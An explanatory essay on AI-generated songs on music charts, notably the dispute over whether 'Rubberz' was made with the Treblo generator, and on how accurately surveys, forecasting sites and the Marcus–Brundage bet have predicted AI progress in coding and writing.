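Nobody has established who wrote "Walk My Walk". TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart* reports that the credits list a songwriter, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, whose name otherwise appears only in connection with another AI music project. The credits list no human singer. Breaking Rust doesn't claim to have used AI, but the act's pictures and videos are plainly AI-generated. Thubron, in *This AI country singer just became Billboard's number one*, played several of its clips and at first thought they all came from the same song, a similarity that a chart ranking individual songs doesn't measure.

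Fenix Flexin, a Los Angeles rapper from the group Shoreline Mafia, released "Rubberz" on 5 June 2026. It is an '80s-style synth-pop song sung in a British accent. Complex calls it the first fully AI-generated track on the Hot 100, the main US singles chart, but the evidence does not show that AI generated all of it.

Meomuru is a project of two producers, Lee and Choi, who had already worked on ballads for well-known Korean singers. Their song about failing to become the adult one had imagined came out in June 2026 and spread as background music for short videos. It was No. 29 on the Melon chart by 2 October and No. 1 on 13 November, ahead of girl groups with devoted fans, and it stayed there for more than a week. Two newspapers agree that people wrote the lyrics but differ on how much of the music AI made. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI-generated ballad conquers Melon chart* says that Lee and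 Choi wrote the lyrics, then used AI for the arrangement, melody and vocals. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* credits Suno, an AI music generator, only with the vocals and lists songwriting among the human contributions. The producers' YouTube description says that AI helps them give form to their lyrics through melodies, which fits the JoongAng account better.

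### Who wrote "Rubberz"?

Listeners suspected that the song used AI even before it was released. When an interviewer asked Fenix Flexin about this on 2 June, he explained why people might think so but didn't deny it, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026). After the release, he denied it on Instagram, writing that he had "recorded same as all music I do", apart from some effects and a fake accent. He also told the interview show Channel 5 that he had freestyled the lyrics. The credited producer, Purps on the Beat, also denied using AI.

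*Is Fenix Flexin Using AI For "Rubberz" Hit?* (illseed, 2026) reports that Fenix Flexin also sang parts of the song unaccompanied to answer his critics. This could show that he knew the song, but he would have had to learn it for performances no matter who wrote it. The musicians interviewed for POW's *Did Fenix Flexin Make the Song of the Summer—Or Did AI?* (2026) all believed that he had used AI but disagreed about how much.

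In late July a producer called Medasin posted a video claiming that the whole song came from Treblo, a little-known song generator that used to be called Sonauto. HotNewHipHop describes his case:

1. Fenix Flexin had posted a snippet before the release, and its file name contained the word "Sonauto".
2. Medasin asked Treblo for a song in this style and got a very similar voice.
3. Treblo's lyrics kept returning to images that also appear in "Rubberz", such as heavy diamond chains, plastic smiles and a face in a champagne glass.

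The file name is strong evidence that the music passed through the app, but it isn't evidence of who wrote the lyrics, because Treblo lets users enter their own. Only the repeated images bear on that question, and they are hard to interpret. Rappers have written about diamond chains and stacks of money for decades, so either a model that learned from their songs or a rapper working alone could produce those lines. The plastic smiles are more distinctive. Treblo also rhymed "finger" with "linger" when asked for rap lyrics in an '80s style, and "Rubberz" rhymes "fingers" with "lingers".

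Treblo might instead have picked up these phrases from "Rubberz", which was a hit by then. Medasin tried to rule this out by replacing the tag "Fenix Flexin" with "Eminem", and he says he got the same lyrics. That shows the phrases don't depend on the rapper's name, but the model could still have trained on the song. Testing a copy of Treblo from before 5 June would be much better. Medasin also selected the matches himself, and a fair comparison would count the lines in "Rubberz" that Treblo's lyrics never resemble.

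Fenix Flexin responded by posting what he said were the song's stems, the separate recordings of each instrument and voice. Medasin replied that anyone can make stems from a finished song with a program called a stem separator (Catlin, 2026, *Is This Song of the Summer Actually Made With AI?*). Fenix Flexin then deleted the post.

On 3 August Treblo released a detector for its own songs. Stereogum ran "Rubberz" through it and got the result "Very likely Treblo" (*Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec*, 2026). Treblo claims that the detector wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. The company stood to gain from a link to a hit song, but the result is convincing even if the true error rate is much higher. Suppose someone had given "Rubberz" a 10% chance of being a Treblo song (odds of 1:9) before the test, and the detector catches 90% of real Treblo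 songs. At the claimed error rate, a positive result multiplies the odds by 9,000, to 1,000:1. If the detector wrongly flagged one song in 100, the odds would still be 10:1, a probability of 91%.

The detector analyses sound, however, so it would presumably give the same answer if the rapper had written all the lyrics himself and typed them into Treblo. Treblo's co-founder Ryan Tremblay said only that someone "appears to have used our model". The text the user typed into Treblo would settle who wrote the lyrics, but nobody has published it.

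Fenix Flexin later made a partial admission in another Instagram comment, quoted by Complex. He wrote that he had never said he didn't use AI, only that it had nothing to do with the recording process. He didn't mention the lyrics. The comment is hard to reconcile with his earlier denial, which was a reply to someone who had called the song AI-generated. The detector's result also casts doubt on his account, because Treblo built the tool for songs that users have barely changed.

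So Treblo very probably made most of the recording. It probably also wrote at least some of the lyrics, but the evidence for that is much weaker and comes mainly from one critic's comparison. Journalists, musicians and a software company examined this song for months, but most songs get no such attention. Kielty (2026), in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*, reports that about a third of the AI-made or AI-assisted tracks in one study came from people who had labelled them as human-made.

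### How far to trust a lyric credit

The human credits for Monet's songs and for "The Adult I Dreamed Of" also rest largely on what the people involved say. Someone who generated a lyric could gain by claiming to have written it, because Korean copyright protects only the parts of a song that reflect human creativity, and the Grammy awards exclude works without a human contribution.

Lee and Choi are more believable than most because they disclosed the AI vocals in their album description, even though doing so could cost them money. The Korean copyright association currently refuses to register AI-generated songs, so they receive no royalties through it. They were also professionals in the same kind of music before they used Suno. Jones was a poet and has openly said that she uses Suno.

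If these accounts are true, the most successful of the four songs is evidence for human lyricists. The Korea Times attributes part of its popularity to the lyrics, which resonated with listeners in their 30s and 40s. The two cases show that people can write the lyrics themselves and use a song generator for nearly everything else, but two cases are too few to show that songwriters in general prefer to write their own lyrics.

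### Has AI reached the US Top 40?

The AI researchers in the surveys forecast when AI could produce a song good enough to reach the US Top 40. The answer depends on how one interprets that milestone.

No AI song was known to have entered the Top 40 by early December 2026, so the milestone hasn't been met if it requires an AI song to have charted there. The highest known position is No. 58, reached by "Rubberz". Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* also gives this as the song's peak. But "Rubberz" might have passed as Fenix Flexin's own work if he had chosen a less surprising style and renamed his file, and a Top 40 artist could have hidden the use of AI in this way.

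If it is enough that an AI song *could* have reached the top 40 of the Hot 100, AI has probably met the milestone. This reading is closest to the survey, which asked about feasibility. The top 40 can't require much better music than AI has already helped make, since "Rubberz" came within 18 places of it and a song with AI vocals, and probably an AI melody, reached number one on Melon in Korea. The main doubt is that the survey asked for a system that produces the entire song, including the words. People wrote the words of the Korean song and may have written those of "Rubberz".

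This reading is also easy to satisfy because AI generates so many songs. Suno produces 7 million a day, or about 2.6 billion a year, according to a company document cited by Music Times. If only one in ten million were good enough for the Top 40, there would be about 255 of them every year, although someone would still have to find them. The probability that the milestone has been met seems to be about 80%. If it has, it was met slightly before the 2027 date in the original survey paper.

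The answer is also no if the song must have AI-written lyrics and must have charted. No such song is known to have reached the Top 40, and it is not certain that one has reached even the Hot 100. Of the three readings, only this one is directly about lyrics, and it is the one on which the charts provide the least evidence.

### What else puts a song on a chart

Most people now stream music, so a song can top a download chart with few sales. In April 2026 "Celebrate Me", by an AI act called IngaRose, topped the US and global charts of Apple's iTunes store. If "Rubberz" was the first AI song on the Hot 100, as Complex and Stereogum report, then "Celebrate Me" had not reached that chart. Showbiz411's *More Fake AI Songs on iTunes Top 100* (2026), a hostile column, complained in May that AI acts made up a fifth of the iTunes top 20. It asked whether somebody was manipulating the chart but gave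 no evidence of this.

Some people set up software to play AI songs on streaming services so that they can collect the royalties. Thubron cites a 2025 estimate by Deezer that AI music accounted for 0.5% of streams on its service and that seven in ten of those streams were fraudulent, which leaves genuine listening to AI music at 0.15% of all streams. The estimate covers many obscure tracks and can't be applied to an individual hit, but it is a good reason to distrust an unknown act's stream count until someone has checked it.

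Fenix Flexin, who performed "Rubberz", was already famous from Shoreline Mafia, which had been very successful in the Los Angeles area. Several established rappers publicly praised a video of him performing the song, and the argument about AI gave people another reason to listen. An identical recording by a stranger might have gone nowhere. A song can also benefit from other people's fame. The Korea Times' *AI-assisted songs storm Korean music charts* (2026) describes how "GG EZ", another song made with AI, spread through dance videos by K-pop stars, including Jung Kook of BTS.

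Novelty explains the Korean No. 1 less well. The Korea Times reports that many listeners learned only afterwards that the voice was artificial, so they can't have chosen the song for that reason. The song also had no famous singer, and it rose over five months, by which time a stunt would normally have faded. It is the best evidence among the four cases that the public will choose AI music for its own sake. The music critic Park Hee-a told the newspaper that people can no longer tell AI music from human music, but a chart can't establish that because it doesn't test whether listeners can identify AI songs.

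Critics' opinions don't settle how good these songs are either. A HotNewHipHop (2026) review of "Rubberz" called it one of the year's most welcome surprises and praised its mix of boasting and more emotional writing. Stereogum called it "genuinely terrible" two months later, when the evidence that AI was used to make it was much stronger. The critics may have different tastes, or Stereogum's critic may have liked the song less because of how it was made.

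### Human hits need luck and money too

Human songs reach the charts in much the same way. Record companies pay for promotion, weak songs by famous singers sell, and plenty of human hits began as background music for short videos. People can buy fake streams for human songs too. Dismissing "Rubberz" because Fenix Flexin was already famous would mean dismissing a good part of the Top 40.

This reply is fair if the claim is that AI can make songs the public will choose, because AI and human songs with famous performers have had similar help and passed the same test. But if fame and promotion carry many human songs into the Top 40, those songs aren't a selection of the best human writing, and an AI that matches them hasn't matched the best songwriters.

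The number of AI songs that fail to chart also matters. In the study that Kielty reports, nearly 40% of new music was AI-generated or AI-assisted. If those tracks were as likely as others to become hits, about 16 songs in the Top 40 would involve AI, but none is known to. Some of that gap must come from undisclosed use, and much of it must arise because established artists backed by record companies still make most of their music without a song generator. A fairer comparison would follow new acts with no record company or following, some using AI and some not, and count how many in each group found an audience.

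## Forecasting tournaments and a bet on code and writing

Whether AI has reached the US Top 40 depends on how one reads a survey question. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to prevent such disputes by fixing the measure and the deadline before anyone answers, and have done so for several coding benchmarks. Forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. No tournament seems to have included a question about lyrics. The nearest equivalent is a bet between Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which covers books and screenplays as well as long programs.

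### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest asked people to predict AI's scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 who took part. An unusually high share, 73%, claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. The group was also unusually optimistic about the pace of progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

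Three of the benchmarks consist largely of coding. SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 repairs to open-source projects. Cybench has tasks from professional security competitions, in which entrants find and exploit weaknesses in software. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. A score of 0 means the AI's result performs the same as the code it started with, and a score of 1 means it matches the level that human experts reached.

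| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench, although the result covers only five of the seven problems. On Cybench, forecasters expected AI to gain 27 points, and it gained 47. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 16 points above the starting score, and AI gained nine. The organisers added that starting score several weeks after the survey opened, and some forecasters seem to have used the older score of 55%.

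Some forecasters explained their answers in writing. Based on these notes, Epoch AI suspects that people underestimated Cybench scores partly because they considered how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected companies not to publicize high scores, because the scores might suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. Anyone predicting a published score has to forecast both how well models will perform and whether companies will report the results.

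The forecasting error on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain. Forecasters argued that companies tuned their models for this benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and doubts that faulty tasks held scores down, because it estimates that 5 to 10% of tasks are faulty. OpenAI's audit found a larger share. By its count, a model that solved every valid problem without having seen the answers would score 83.6%, so a score of 88% would have required passing some tests that reject correct fixes. The forecasters may have predicted the models' ability correctly but misjudged the benchmark.

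Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The shares of ranges that did, shown in the table, aren't far from the 80% that good calibration requires. But everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so the 130 ranges for Cybench amount to one test of the group. The same people did much worse at forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

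### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and often to members of the public.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The benchmark uses problems from programming contests, including the ICPC and the IOI, and its makers keep adding new ones to limit contamination. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, reported that the best model solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt, without external tools, and none of the hard ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted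 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, already matching the 2030 forecast.

That set had only 15 hard problems. A reader noted in a comment under the article that the four best earlier models had each solved one, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The expert forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems out of 15, so it was off by about three. The difference probably wasn't luck, though, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more only about 5% of the time. The forecast also looks low given what people knew by then, since OpenAI's models had already solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC final.

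The panel did not agree about any of this. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

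| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 80% horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

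All three groups had expected slow growth. Going from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December means doubling about every 216 days, close to the 207 days METR originally measured. In January, METR had published much faster rates. Starting from 1.5 hours, a doubling time of 131 days would have given about six hours by the end of December, and 89 days would have given about 11.

The later evidence favours the faster rates. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a working week, and its 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter, as for earlier models, then its 80% horizon is between four and ten hours. That would exceed all three forecasts for 2026 and might already meet the eight-hour milestone. This estimate depends on the rough figure for Astra. But even at the old rate of one doubling every 207 days, the 80% horizon would rise from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours to eight by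 February 2027. The experts' date of 2030 makes sense only if they expected the trend to slow sharply.

Experts and superforecasters usually give similar answers, and the institute found that where they differ, experts tend to expect more progress. The eight-hour question is an exception, as the superforecasters' date is two years earlier than the experts'. The public was the most cautious group on both questions. Forecasts of faster progress have been more accurate so far, so the superforecasters have been slightly more accurate than the experts, whose forecast for 2026 was only six minutes shorter.

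### "Approximately human-level output"

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into a community prediction. In September 2021 it opened a question about when tests would show a language model producing "approximately human-level output". The median answer of the 36 forecasters who answered was 5 June 2024, with a 25% chance by May 2023 and a 75% chance by February 2027.

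June 2024 passed, and the question was still open in November 2025. The headline doesn't specify a task, comparison group or judge, so in 2024 someone could have answered yes based on cover letters or no based on novels. In June 2026 Metaculus still listed the question with a median date two years in the past. Most of the 36 forecasters probably hadn't updated their answers, though they may have thought that such a model already existed and nobody had closed the question.

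A question about a numerical score, such as perplexity, would have been easier to settle. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 12 equally likely words each time. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model on the Penn Treebank*, asked for the best score by the end of 2024 on that standard collection of text. Metaculus opened this question on the same day as the one about human-level output. The community predicted 19.9, barely better than the 20.5 that GPT-3 had already scored, but Metaculus annulled the question, so the forecast has no result.

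Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about human-level writing. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. They were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56%. A model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each did no better than the rest. The gap was much smaller for tokens that were whole words. People may have struggled with the way the software splits text, but Shlegeris and colleagues couldn't separate that effect from the effect of leaving out the other tokens.

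GPT-3 was therefore far better than people at predicting text and still scored 0% on HumanEval's short programming exercises. Some writers had compared GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 with a human perplexity of 12. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed and did not predict any text. The study's researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak models and extended it far beyond them.

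### Waiting for somebody to run the test

Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems* (2021) had a clearer threshold. The problems come from the hardest section of APPS, a 2021 benchmark of 10,000 programming problems, and the AI must solve them on its first try.

The median was 18 March 2027 in February 2025, 5 April 2027 in July and 8 April 2027 in November. Between July and November, OpenAI's models solved every problem at the ICPC final, yet the median moved three days later. Some forecasters may not have returned to update their forecasts, as with the question about human-level output. Others may have distinguished between what AI can do and what will settle the question, since the models at the ICPC could try again after a wrong answer and the problems weren't from APPS.

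*APPS*, a guide to running the benchmark, gives GPT-4 a score of 16% on the competition problems, from a sample of only 50. Developers now prefer to report results on newer tests. A model could be able to pass 80% for years before anyone published its score, and the median would then be a forecast of when someone runs the test and publishes the result. A model tested today might also have seen many of the solutions during training, which the question's headline doesn't mention.

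On Metaculus, a handful of forecasters predicted the best first-attempt score on the easiest section of APPS for each year from 2022 to 2025. Their median forecast for 2022 was 11.9%, which was too optimistic, as the result was 7.08%. For 2023 they were too pessimistic, with a median of 42.5% and a result of 54.5%.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage set out a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by then. If it can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have promised to donate their own amount even if they win, so each risks only the right to choose which charity gets their money.

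If *p* is the probability that AI manages eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when

2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 10/11, or 91%. Brundage should accept the bet only if he thinks the chance is higher than that, and Marcus should accept if he thinks it is lower. Marcus could therefore believe Brundage will probably win and still find the bet attractive. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

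In early January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, far below the forecast of 91%. If he wins, the 91% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01 and theirs will get 0.69. If he loses, the scores will be 0.83 and 0.03.

These are the tasks closest to code and creative writing, in the original words:

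| Kind of work | What the AI must do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Program | "Reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" | from a description in ordinary language or by talking to "a non-expert user"; "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count" |
| Books | "write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction" | "With little or no human involvement" |
| Screenplays | "write Oscar-caliber screenplays" | the same |

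The tasks also include writing short biographies and obituaries that are as good as those in the New York Times and have no obvious fabrications, but they don't include writing lyrics.

Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) used almost the same wording for the programming task in an earlier wager about AGI. The most troublesome word in the task is "bug-free", because testers can find bugs but can't show that none are left. The prediction market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* uses "reasonably" bug-free instead, because its creator considered the original wording silly and untestable. Traders put the chance that an AI will meet this looser standard at 80%.

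Professional programmers rarely meet the standard if it is taken literally. The last Zig version of Bun had about 535,000 lines, and Jarred Sumner counted 128 bugs in it that the AI translation fixed. That is one bug for every 4,200 lines. If those bugs were spread at random, a 10,000-line stretch had about a 9% chance of containing none. To write 10,000 lines without a bug "reliably", say nine times out of ten, an AI could average no more than about one bug in every 95,000 lines.

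"Gluing together" is also open to dispute, because almost every modern program relies on libraries and the bet doesn't limit how much of the work they may do. Ren, who lists forecasts he is willing to bet on, has a more specific question. By the end of 2028, an AI would have to rewrite an established open-source project with more than 500,000 lines of C in Rust, and most of the open-source community would have to accept the result after several months. The wording "mostly agree" could still cause trouble, but the question fixes the size, the starting point and the waiting period. Bun's translation would miss on a technicality, because the original was in Zig.

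The literary tasks have a different problem, because "Pulitzer-caliber" could mean as good as the average winner, the weakest winner or a typical finalist. A Pulitzer jury chooses from one year's books and needn't explain what the minimum standard is. Many prize-winning non-fiction books also depend on interviews and archival research that an AI may not be able to do, however well it writes. If an editor picks the best of 50 AI novels, the judges have to decide whether that counts as "little" human involvement.

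Marcus and Brundage leave such decisions to a panel that both must accept. The judges are to ask whether a task is feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and shouldn't fail an AI merely because nobody has tried the task. The panel could commission a program and have it tested. It would be much harder to rule that an AI could have written a great novel when no such novel exists.

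### Where the tasks stand

Brundage can lose two of the ten tasks and still win. Three of them call for work at the very top of a field: the books, the screenplays and the "Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries. Even if he were certain of the other seven, including the bug-free program, he would still need one of these three. To reach a 91% chance of winning, he would have to give each of the three a 55% chance if they were independent. They surely aren't, since one very capable model might do all three, so he would have to give each an even higher chance.

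Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of that year's forecasts, rated this prediction correct and said AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

Since then, Brundage's position has improved most on the programming task. The translation of Bun cost about $165,000 in computing at normal prices, well within the bet's guideline, and produced far more than 10,000 lines. But an expert supervised it, and the agents worked from an existing program and its tests, while the bet requires starting from a description in ordinary language. A lenient panel would probably pass current AI on this task, but a panel that took "bug-free" literally would fail it, and would fail nearly all human programmers too.

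There is much less evidence on the books and screenplays. The closest is the 2025 experiment in which experts preferred a fine-tuned model's prose to that of trained writers. Those passages were at most 450 words long, and each imitated a known author. A 90,000-word novel is 200 times as long and has to stay coherent throughout. Marcus still seems more likely to win, mainly because Brundage needs a panel to accept at least one of the three hardest tasks as done.

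### Do forecasters err in one direction?

These are the coding forecasts with a numerical result, or at least a partial one:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory problems, first year | 11.9% | 7.08% | too high |
| APPS introductory problems, second year | 42.5% | 54.5% | too low |
| RE-Bench, 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
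| Cybench, 2025 | 62% | 82% | too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | too low |
| 80% time horizon, 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | at least 3.1 hours, probably 4 to 10 | probably too low |

Apart from RE-Bench, four forecasts were too low and two too high. Six coin tosses would produce at least four heads about a third of the time, so the count alone doesn't show that forecasters tended to guess low. The sizes of the errors are more informative. On the benchmarks with percentage scores, the low forecasts missed by 12 to 20 points and the high ones by five to seven. The Forecasting Research Institute had also found experts and superforecasters too cautious on three earlier benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

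Forecasters' caution can prove right on yes-or-no questions. In *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (Beck, 2024), 489 forecasters gave about a 1% chance, and no AI won that year. OpenAI won the AtCoder finals two years later.

The error also depends on who is forecasting. The academic researchers in the AI Impacts surveys were still predicting when AI would write quicksort after it had already done so, while Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code too soon. The errors of AI Digest's enthusiasts fell between these two. Among them, those who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly less accurately than the others, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be chance.

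### Why lyrics have no such record

An organiser can settle a question about SWE-bench by looking up a score that a company has published to advertise its model, but would have to run a blind test to settle one about lyrics.

Paying for the votes is easier than choosing the human lyrics, getting permission to use them and finding songs that the voters don't already know. Distinguishing a 55% preference for AI lyrics from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 780 votes from different people. At two minutes each, that is 26 hours of listening or reading, which would cost a few hundred dollars at $15 an hour.

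Forecasters would also have no baseline to extrapolate from. The AI Digest group could start from a published score on SWE-bench Verified, even if some used an outdated one. Someone forecasting how often listeners will prefer AI lyrics in 2028 would first have to guess how often they prefer them now. The first tournament would therefore mostly show what forecasters think of today's lyrics. Only a second round, with the same human lyrics and a similar group of listeners, could begin to show whether forecasters can predict a change.

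## How to judge the next claim

Nobody has run a tournament on lyrics, and most new claims about code won't have one either, so the best way to start judging a new claim is to look at how earlier ones turned out. In this table, "too early" means that AI had achieved less by the forecast date than people expected, and "too late" means that AI reached the expected level before that date.

| Claim | Comparison group | Judge | Outcome | Forecast was |
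|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016: simple Python code by 2024 | none | none named | AI did it by about 2021 | too late |
| AI researchers, 2016: a US Top 40 song by 2027 | songs in the Top 40 | none named | probably feasible in 2026, but no known chart entry | undecidable so far |
| Sequoia, 2022: draft product from a description by 2025 | none | none named | simple web applications by the end of 2025 | about right, read leniently |
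| Sequoia, 2022: text better than the average human's by 2025 | the average human | none named | depends on the kind of writing | undecidable |
| Amodei, March 2025: 90% of code by September 2025 | none | companies' own counts | about 50% at Google that fall | too early |
| Developers in METR's first trial, 2025: AI cuts their time by 24% | themselves without AI | a clock | 19% more time | too early |
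| AI Digest survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | none | automated tests | 80.9% | too early |
| AI Digest survey: 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | none | automated tests | 82% | too late |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2025: 33% on hard contest problems by the end of 2030 | none | automated tests | 33% on a small set soon after the survey | too late |
| Deezer, 2025: 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music | one rock track from 1970 | 9,000 adults | about 3% labelled all three tracks correctly | undecidable from three tracks |
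| Metaculus, 2021: "approximately human-level output" by June 2024 | none | none named | question still open in 2026 | undecidable |
| Brundage against Marcus: eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | from ordinary professionals to prizewinners | a panel that both accept | open | open |

All seven claims with a clear verdict are about code. Six of them name no comparison group, but people could still grade them because each came with a number or a program that either worked or didn't. Without human scores, though, these results don't show whether AI codes as well as people.

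The academic researchers and the institute's experts expected progress too late, while Amodei and METR's developers expected it too early. AI also passes narrow tests well before it can do the whole job. OpenAI's system beat the world's best contest programmers in 2026. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the company's agents, working alone, complete only 35% of research tasks that would take a programmer four to eight hours.

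### Seven steps

1. Fill in the six blanks: task, comparison group, judge, threshold, date and probability. If the speaker left one open, choose a reading and write it down before looking at the evidence.
2. Ask what the evidence measured. A download chart measures popularity and a share of merged lines measures adoption, so neither can establish competence.
3. Find out how similar forecasts did, and start from their success rate.
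4. Extend a trend only if somebody has measured the same quantity on the same scale for several years.
5. Lower the estimate if the evidence comes from tests and the claim is about ordinary work.
6. Work out who will decide the outcome, what they will accept as proof and what happens if nobody checks.
7. State a probability, and say which news would raise or lower it.

The success rate of similar forecasts is called a base rate. It helps to check it before the details of the claim, because people who start from an impressive demonstration tend to adjust their estimates too little afterwards.

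A reader can also use a base rate to correct someone else's forecast. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, AI achieved eight of the 32 tasks by dates that respondents had given less than a 10% chance. So when these researchers gave an event a 10% chance, it happened at least one time in four. ChatGPT achieved five of the eight, and if those five count as one surprise, the rate falls to four in 28, or one in seven. A reader could therefore treat a 10% forecast from such a group as roughly 15 to 25%. That correction may now be too large, because the researchers have since moved their dates earlier.

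The hard part is deciding which past forecasts are similar to the new one. If the new forecast is by a company head, Amodei's prediction about code is the closest match, but a single case is a poor guide. Adding forecasts by academics gives more cases, most of which erred in the opposite direction. When two reasonable sets of past forecasts give very different base rates, a fair starting estimate is somewhere between them.

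### A code claim: 40-hour tasks by the end of 2027

Suppose somebody claims that AI will complete 40-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2027. The claim has a task length, a threshold and a date, but leaves out who would need 40 hours and whether an unreleased model would count. METR times newcomers to a project, so a 40-hour task on its scale might take a maintainer a day or even a few hours. This example uses METR's scale and counts only public models.

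Code has a scale and several years of measurements, so it makes sense to extend the trend. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The number of doublings from there to 40 hours is

log₂(40 / 3.1) ≈ 3.7

| Doubling time | Time needed | 40 hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 months | April 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | August 2027 |
| 7 months | 26 months | July 2028 |

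The claim comes true on this scale if the doubling time is below about 5.4 months, or 163 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a second-hand summary, gives METR's latest fit for models since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At 158 days, the claim would still come true, with less than three weeks to spare.

The starting value is less certain than it looks, but it matters less than the doubling time. Naam gives 4 hours for the same model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that errors in METR's task lengths probably make its 80% horizons too short. It says they should perhaps be 20% longer, but that anything from 0 to 50% is possible. At a four-month doubling time, starting from 4 hours would bring the date forward by only about six weeks.

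Progress could also speed up, as METR found at Anthropic, but much of that acceleration comes from unreleased models, which this version of the claim excludes. Progress could slow down instead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown. If the companies acted on it, a public model might reach the 40-hour mark later than the trend suggests.

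A probability of about 75% seems reasonable for tasks like METR's. The recent trend supports the claim, and forecasts based on slower rates have already been too low twice. The other 25% allows for a slowdown and for week-long tasks being harder than the shorter ones suggest.

### From the test to the office

The same claim about ordinary work deserves a much lower probability. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work that METR itself lists. Software can score every task automatically, so solutions need less judgement. The AI doesn't have to work or compete with anyone else. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource efficiently, and in very few does a mistake have severe consequences. A programmer at a bank may face all these difficulties.

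OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and this autumn. The odds of success therefore rose from 0.15 to 0.54, or 3.6-fold in about seven months. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach 4:1, or 80%, in about September 2027. Agents would presumably take longer to reach 80% on forty-hour tasks. The September 2027 estimate may also be too early, because Naam found only slow growth since June. On the other hand, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, which could hide some of the progress.

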